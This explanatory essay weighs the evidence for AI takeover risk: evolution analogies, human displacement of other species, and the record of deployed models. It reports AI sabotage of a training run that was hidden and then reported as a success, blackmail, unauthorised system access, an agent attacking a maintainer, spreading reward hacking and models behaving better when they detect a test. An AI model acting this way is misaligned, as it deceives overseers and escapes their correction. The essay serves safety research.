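Hubinger and colleagues use humans as a biological example. To a first approximation, natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success at passing on genes, including the copies that relatives carry. Selection produced brains that can plan, but people seldom care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.

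They also give a reason to expect training to produce planners. Suppose that the world contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own way of acting. The base optimizer can do a total amount of work $P$, and it costs $f(x)$ to build a network that does an amount $x$ of planning for itself whenever it faces a situation. The rest of the work is spread across all the situations, so each one gets

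$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

An extra unit of planning ability is worth building if it takes fewer than $N$ units of work. In a varied world $N$ is large, so planning ability is usually worth building. On this account, plants follow simple fixed rules because their responses to every situation had to evolve in advance, whereas animals with brains can work out what to do on the spot.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny", and called it an illustration and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist. It is still used as an illustration, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents contraception and the taste for sweet food as the famous example.

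Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make more of it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, begins with squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct and probably don't know that winter is coming. A squirrel that stored food as part of a plan to reproduce would need a far more sophisticated brain, and its ancestors had to survive the winter before they could evolve one. Similarly, humans evolved a liking for sugar, which helped them survive when sweetness was a good sign of nutrition. They later learned to make food that is sweeter than anything in nature and bad for them.

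Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI. If developers reward a system when users approve of its answers, the goals "help people" and "make people say that you helped" fit the training data equally well. The difference may hardly matter while the system is weak. They expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to satisfy its odd drives in ways that have nothing to do with people, and to cause human extinction as a side effect.

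### Pope's objections

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that none of this should influence anyone's forecast. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that natural selection never trained human behaviour directly. It selected genes, which build a brain with certain rewards and a certain way of learning, and the brain then gets its values from experience. Someone who grows up with contraception therefore has a new brain that has learned from different data (in Pope's terms, a fresh training run), rather than an ancestral brain placed in a strange environment. The fear about AI is that the same system will behave well in training and badly afterwards, and Pope does not think that human evolution is an example of this.

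When an AI system starts to learn the wrong thing, developers can also stop the training, examine the system and change what they reward, whereas natural selection cannot correct a person's learning while it is happening.

The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title refers to a related prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who make this prediction often cite how fast humans advanced after millions of years of slow change. Pope attributes this speed to culture. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the genes. In other animals, nearly everything an individual has learned is lost when it dies. If humans pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster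 than genes do.

AI developers have no such wasted learning to recover, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model. Pope writes that to repeat the human case, they would have to build an inner learner whose rewards do not include human aims, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers would have nothing to learn when its cars exploded. He still thinks AI could advance very quickly, for example by doing AI research, but he expects most alignment methods to keep working when it does.

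### Is it really no evidence?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's claim of no evidence cannot be right. If civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and humans consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, most people would find that at least a little reassuring about AI, so the opposite observation must be at least a little worrying. The logic is sound, but it does not show how worrying the observation is, and if Pope is right about the causes, it is hardly worrying at all.

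Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's conditions are stricter than necessary. An inner learner only has to be better than the outer process at what matters, not billions of times stronger, and supervision helps only if it is effective. Natural selection does supervise culture to some extent, since groups that have few children tend to stay small, but this worked better when culture changed slowly.

He draws the opposite lesson about fresh training runs. If values depend so much on the details of training, the next AI could turn out quite different from the last, because developers will train it on new data with new methods. This is a fair reply, although developers at least partly control those details.

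The two sides never agreed about the carmaker analogy. Mowshowitz wrote that if the company that built the world's best cars had used landmines as hubcaps, people would learn something about how far to trust carmakers. In a comment under his response, someone who appears to be Pope replied that evolution is not a human organisation and does not fail for the same reasons.

Others doubt that humans have failed by the standard of natural selection. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence enormously increased human reproductive success. It also argues that if intelligence usually stopped serving reproduction, there should be traces of clever species that died out as a result, such as "intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly went extinct". The absence of such traces is poor evidence, because perhaps no earlier species became that intelligent. The eight billion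 people now alive are better evidence, though in more than half of all countries women now have too few children to sustain the population in the long run.

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* concedes that many people care a great deal about having children. But parents would not stop loving a child who somehow gave up its genome, so once technology allowed this, parents could love their children without passing on any of their genes. This is a thought experiment about the future, and so far loving children and passing on genes have mostly gone together.

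People also dispute the biology, because natural selection does not aim at anything. A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* agrees that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy shorthand but still finds natural selection a reasonable analogy.

### The exchange over the 2025 book

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill found the evolution analogy of limited value. Developers are trying to make AI that behaves well in unfamiliar situations, whereas nothing in evolution was trying to produce creatures that would pursue fitness in them. Developers can also test a system in a wide range of situations, shape it in detail, look inside it to some extent, and train it away from seeking power.

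In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that developers have tools that evolution lacked, but thinks these are very unlikely to be enough in a race to superintelligence. He then restates the argument without evolution, saying that training for success tends to produce a mixture of conflicting drives, that current AI systems show signs of such a mixture, and that developers patch the symptoms without understanding the causes. Testing does not reassure him either, and he compares an AI that passes tests to a general with too few soldiers for a coup, whose good behavior is a poor guide to what he would do with enough.

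MacAskill replied that he does take the danger seriously, and gave 1% to 40% as an example of a high but not extreme risk of AI takeover. He could not see how anyone could be so confident that all the work on alignment would fall short. Human evolution does not settle whether it will. If the argument rests on Bensinger's restatement, evolution is only an illustration, and the evidence has to come from existing AI systems.

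### Dogs, genomes and neural networks

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, another response to the book, compares gradient descent to dog breeding instead of natural selection. Breeders, like AI developers, choose both the environment and the traits they reward. Over about ten thousand years, dogs have developed lower stress hormone levels than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

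Domestic animals also provide more than one trial, which is an advantage over human evolution. But no breeder has produced an animal with anything like human intelligence, so these trials are much less extreme than the case people worry about, superintelligent AI. The essay acknowledges that superintelligent dogs might prefer to replace us with better owners.

It also notes that people took thousands of years to develop the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had little chance of making them value it. A language model can already explain both genetic fitness and human welfare. That doesn't mean it cares about human welfare, but developers at least have a concept to work with.

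Evolution and AI training also differ in how much information they can set directly. The human genome has about three billion bases, or 750 megabytes, and has to specify a whole brain indirectly. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a model directly. The language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. Hubinger and colleagues thought that the genome's limited capacity might favour planners, because a general ability to plan is a compact substitute for a long list of rules. This makes evolution a somewhat pessimistic guide to whether AI training will produce planners.

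Yudkowsky and Soares draw a gloomier conclusion in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. They argue that genes had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection gave some people real honesty, which was simpler, whereas a large neural network has room for the guide. In *Human Values Are Contingent* they add that empathy may have begun as a shortcut, in which early humans used their own brains to model other humans. An AI cannot take that shortcut because it does not start with a humanlike brain.

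They also think evolution would almost certainly not produce the same values if it ran again. That is a good reason not to count on machines being kind, and also a reason not to infer much from the outcome of evolution's only run.

### What happened when modern humans arrived

The other comparison does not depend on a theory of how minds acquire goals. Nick Bostrom pointed out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later used the term "gorilla problem" for the prospect of humans ending up in the same position.

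A hundred thousand years ago, modern humans shared the world with Neanderthals, Denisovans and at least two small-bodied human species on islands in south-east Asia. Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. By about 30,000 years ago, as far as anyone knows, only modern humans were left.

The timing suggests that modern humans were responsible for the Neanderthals' extinction, but researchers disagree about the roles of competition for food, violence, disease and an unstable climate. Ancient DNA shows that some Neanderthal groups were small and inbred, so a little bad luck might have been enough to wipe them out. It also shows that the two species had children together, and most people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Modern humans did not always displace Neanderthals. They had reached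 the eastern Mediterranean by about 120,000 years ago, yet Neanderthals were living there tens of thousands of years later.

Large animals provide more cases. Australia lost most of its largest species after people arrived, and North America lost about 70% of its genera of large mammals near the end of the last ice age. From the 1960s, the American scientist Paul Martin argued that hunters caused the extinctions. His critics replied that the climate was changing rapidly at the time and that few sites show clear signs of hunting. In Australia, the dates of both the extinctions and people's arrival are uncertain by thousands of years.

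Evidence from islands strengthens the case that humans were responsible for these extinctions. New Zealand's moa, giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of the first Polynesian settlement around 1300, with no comparable change in climate. Mammoths survived on remote Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, for thousands of years after they had vanished from the mainland. Climate probably contributed on some continents, but the whole pattern is hard to explain without people. Large animals breed slowly, so hunters could have wiped them out unintentionally by killing slightly more each year than were born.

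Every other species of great ape is now endangered or critically endangered, mainly because people clear forests, hunt and spread disease. But people also protect apes, and the mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes have more than doubled in number since falling to about 250 in the early 1980s. Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for having no compelling explanation for why humans keep monkeys around. The obvious explanation is that some people care about monkeys, but whether an AI would care about people is the question in dispute.

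### From apes to machines

People design AI systems and decide which ones are reproduced, whereas apes had no such control over humans. AI systems run on electricity, so they do not compete with people for food as modern humans competed with Neanderthals. They might still compete for land and energy, and they could be deadly without being hostile, just as humans wiped out the moa without hostility towards them.

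People's control over selection may also weaken. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models systems that design their own successors, rather than changing by random mutation, while humans decide which systems receive resources. If deceiving the human evaluators helps a system spread more than its real abilities alone would, selection favours deception as well as ability.

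*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) works out when selection would preserve alignment, even though an aligned AI ends up with fewer copies in normal times. Alignment can survive if people reward aligned systems and help them recover from setbacks, but don't do the same for other systems. It disappears if too much of the help goes to self-directed systems, or if AI becomes good enough at recovering without people. People therefore have an influence over AI that Neanderthals never had over modern humans, but they would lose it as machines became more self-sufficient.

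### One species as a sample

The contraception argument falls furthest short of the conditions for a strong natural bound on the number of trials, because it has only one. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* defends using evolution because it is "our only example" of an outer process that produced general intelligence. Let $p$ be the chance that such a process gives a mind the wrong goals. One bad result in one trial has probability $p$, so at 95% confidence it rules out only values below 5%. Even if human evolution were a perfect match for AI training, the danger could be anywhere from 5% to near certainty. The match is also much less exact than the one between a cosmic ray and a proton beam, because the critics dispute whether evolution and AI training share the same mechanism.

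However, a small sample is less of a problem for a warning than for a reassurance. Physicists needed an enormous number of harmless collisions to show that the LHC was safe, but one star clearly destroyed by a cosmic ray would have been a good reason not to run it. Human evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but not how often this happens or whether developers watching for it could prevent it.

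The displacement of other species is easier to observe because their bones remain and it happened many times, on several continents and hundreds of islands. But the newcomers were human every time, so the extinctions are good evidence about humans and much weaker evidence about what other capable newcomers would do.

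## Existing AI systems as evidence about stronger ones

More than a billion people use AI systems, and no global catastrophe has followed. These systems are much more like the AI that people fear than natural selection or silent galaxies are. But they are also weaker than the AI people worry about, and some of them may behave differently when they recognise a test, so their safe record doesn't count in the same way as the Moon's survival did for colliders. If it did, it would be the best evidence anyone has about AI risk.

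### What a billion users can show

Suppose a billion people each give an AI system one task a day. That is about $3.65 \times 10^{11}$ tasks a year. If none of them ends in catastrophe in a year, the same $3/N$ limit as for cosmic-ray collisions puts the chance of catastrophe below about $8 \times 10^{-12}$ per task.

That limit is tiny, but another year of the same use brings just as many tasks, so the limit for the whole year is 3, which rules nothing out. For the next day alone, the limit is 3/365, or a little under 1%. The LHC's own safe record has the same weakness, but nature had already supplied far more trials, whereas the only trials of AI are the ones people have run.

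The limit also applies only to today's models doing the kinds of task they do now, with the same permissions and human checks. A model that answers questions safely might still do harm if it had access to a company's passwords.

The tasks are also not independent trials in the way that collisions are, because every conversation with a given model uses the same trained parameters. If training has left the model with a harmful goal that it would act on only in a rare situation, a billion ordinary conversations might never reveal it. Counting models may be fairer than counting tasks. If developers had released 100 models that differed enough to count separately, the limit for the next one would be 3%, provided it was no more capable than the others.

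Smaller incidents have happened. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had seen no evidence in real deployments of "agentic misalignment", in which an AI agent acts against the wishes of the people it works for. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described a real case. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

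That summer Anthropic also reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes such incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

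None of this came close to a global catastrophe, but AI developers have already seen minor versions of the behaviour they fear, whereas physicists never found even a harmless strangelet.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Some cosmic-ray collisions are more energetic than the LHC's, so physicists could argue from more extreme events to milder ones. With AI, the inference has to go from weaker systems to stronger ones.

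METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how quickly they are getting stronger. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. At that rate, by the time a model has a year's safety record, developers may have others that can handle tasks ten times as long.

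These figures are a rough guide to how much stronger the newer models are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The same proportional increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

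Progress is also uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times Google's. If he is right, dangerous systems may be further off, which would leave more time for trials but make today's trials a poorer guide to those systems.

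Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Cotra guessed in January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

Collider physicists at least knew which quantities to compare, such as the energy of a collision and the size of the nuclei. Nobody knows how long a task an AI system would have to be able to complete, or what other ability it would need, to escape human control, so nobody can say how far today's systems are from that point.

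The Brookhaven committee did argue from weaker collisions to stronger ones in its preferred lunar bound, but theory predicted that higher-energy collisions would produce fewer strangelets. No comparable theory predicts that AI becomes safer as it becomes more capable.

AI companies already try out some stronger systems internally. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model that the company used heavily for coding and other work. Such trials involve far fewer users than a public release, but they test a stronger system before the public can use it.

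The reported results are not reassuring. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that internal models at the two companies had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

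Outsiders can't check these reports the way Kent checked the collider bounds. METR had unusual access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

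### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a proton, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In its 2025 study, Anthropic found that a Claude model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested, and more when it stated that the situation was real. If this is common, test results make models look safer than they are.

Lynch and colleagues recorded signs that models recognized they were being tested in a simulated AI company. The model under test plays a research agent whose team plans to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. Old messages show that the agent objected to the plan, that the project leader overruled it, and that the training run will start that night. The agent has permission to edit the code, so it can comply, refuse, or interfere openly or secretly. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12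 models and used another model to classify the results.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one, it replaced the key data with zeros, so that the training appeared to work but changed nothing, and then reported success.

In 12 of the 20 runs, the model wrote that the scenario might be a test. It carried out secret sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). That difference could easily be chance, so the study does not show that suspecting a test changed what the model did. Lynch and colleagues still found it striking that the model that suspected a test most often also resorted to secret sabotage most often.

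Only one other model, Kimi K2.6, interfered secretly, and it did so in a single run. The remaining ten never did so in 20 runs each, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 14% for each model. The researchers had also adjusted the scenario while trying it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a version adjusted to a different model might have led that model to interfere secretly instead.

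The study could count only the suspicions a model wrote down, and such counts may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

There are two explanations for Claude Sonnet 4.5's low scores on misalignment tests, and both imply that the scores made the model look safer than it was. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls that the model scored 0% on Anthropic's tests but had detected that it was being tested. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes its near-zero rate of blackmail to training on scenarios much like the test. The model misbehaved far more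 often than later Claude models did in situations far from its training.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Kutasov and colleagues wanted training that would improve a model's behaviour in situations unlike those in the training. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training, measuring the amount of each in tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word).

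| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to match Anthropic's principles | 19% |

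One model was trained only to advise other people on their dilemmas, but it then behaved better when it faced temptation itself. It also did better on a separate, broader audit than models trained on close imitations of the tests. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

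There is also some direct evidence about whether safety methods carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods beat those that 28 experienced researchers had devised in up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on. However, public benchmarks can already measure all ten failures, and the more worrying failures may be those that nobody knows how to measure.

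Lindsey's account is less encouraging. Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar situations, the most obvious method they tried, helped very little, and they found better methods by trying many variants. They say they do not fully understand why those methods work, which makes it hard to predict whether they will work on a different model.

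Good behaviour can also disappear when only the model's surroundings change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could see a record of their teammates' work. When it showed that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

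In networks of 256 AI agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is a problem for treating each use of AI as a separate trial, because a long safe record from agents working alone could be a poor guide to how they would behave in a group.

The spread had limits, though. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Within the same conversation, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if they had seen an empty record. That difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Vaid also notes that another team found an earlier Claude model much more likely than an OpenAI model to copy cheats, so the ranking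 of models may depend on the setting.

### Gradual progress or a sudden break

On an optimistic view, developers only have to infer the safety of each model from the one before it, correcting failures along the way, rather than infer the safety of a superintelligence from today's chatbots. Anthropic has used Kutasov and colleagues' methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and seen improvements. The researchers say they are encouraged that the methods will keep working on future Claude models, although they call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

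Other researchers expect a sharp change as models improve. One told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many of the methods that have worked so far would then fail. On this view, a small increase in capability may be enough to produce a model that people can no longer check.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". His plan starts with getting the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and this behaviour then has to carry over to the dangerous ones. Developers can run as many trials as they like on safe inputs, but they can't learn by trial and error on dangerous ones, because a single failure might be irreversible.

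In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thought that choosing between the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection and those an average person would reach would be close, but that he would probably pick Claude's. He was still very worried about alignment in the future.

His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, writing that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, worked on *Teaching Claude Why*. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

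Good behaviour by today's models does little to settle the disagreement, because people who expect a break also expect most models to behave well before it. Suppose today's record would be certain if no break were coming and 90% likely if one were. The record would then multiply the odds against a break by only about 1.1. Training methods are better evidence if they keep working on much stronger models without changes, especially if researchers can explain why. But those results would not reveal a break that happens only once a model can deceive its testers.
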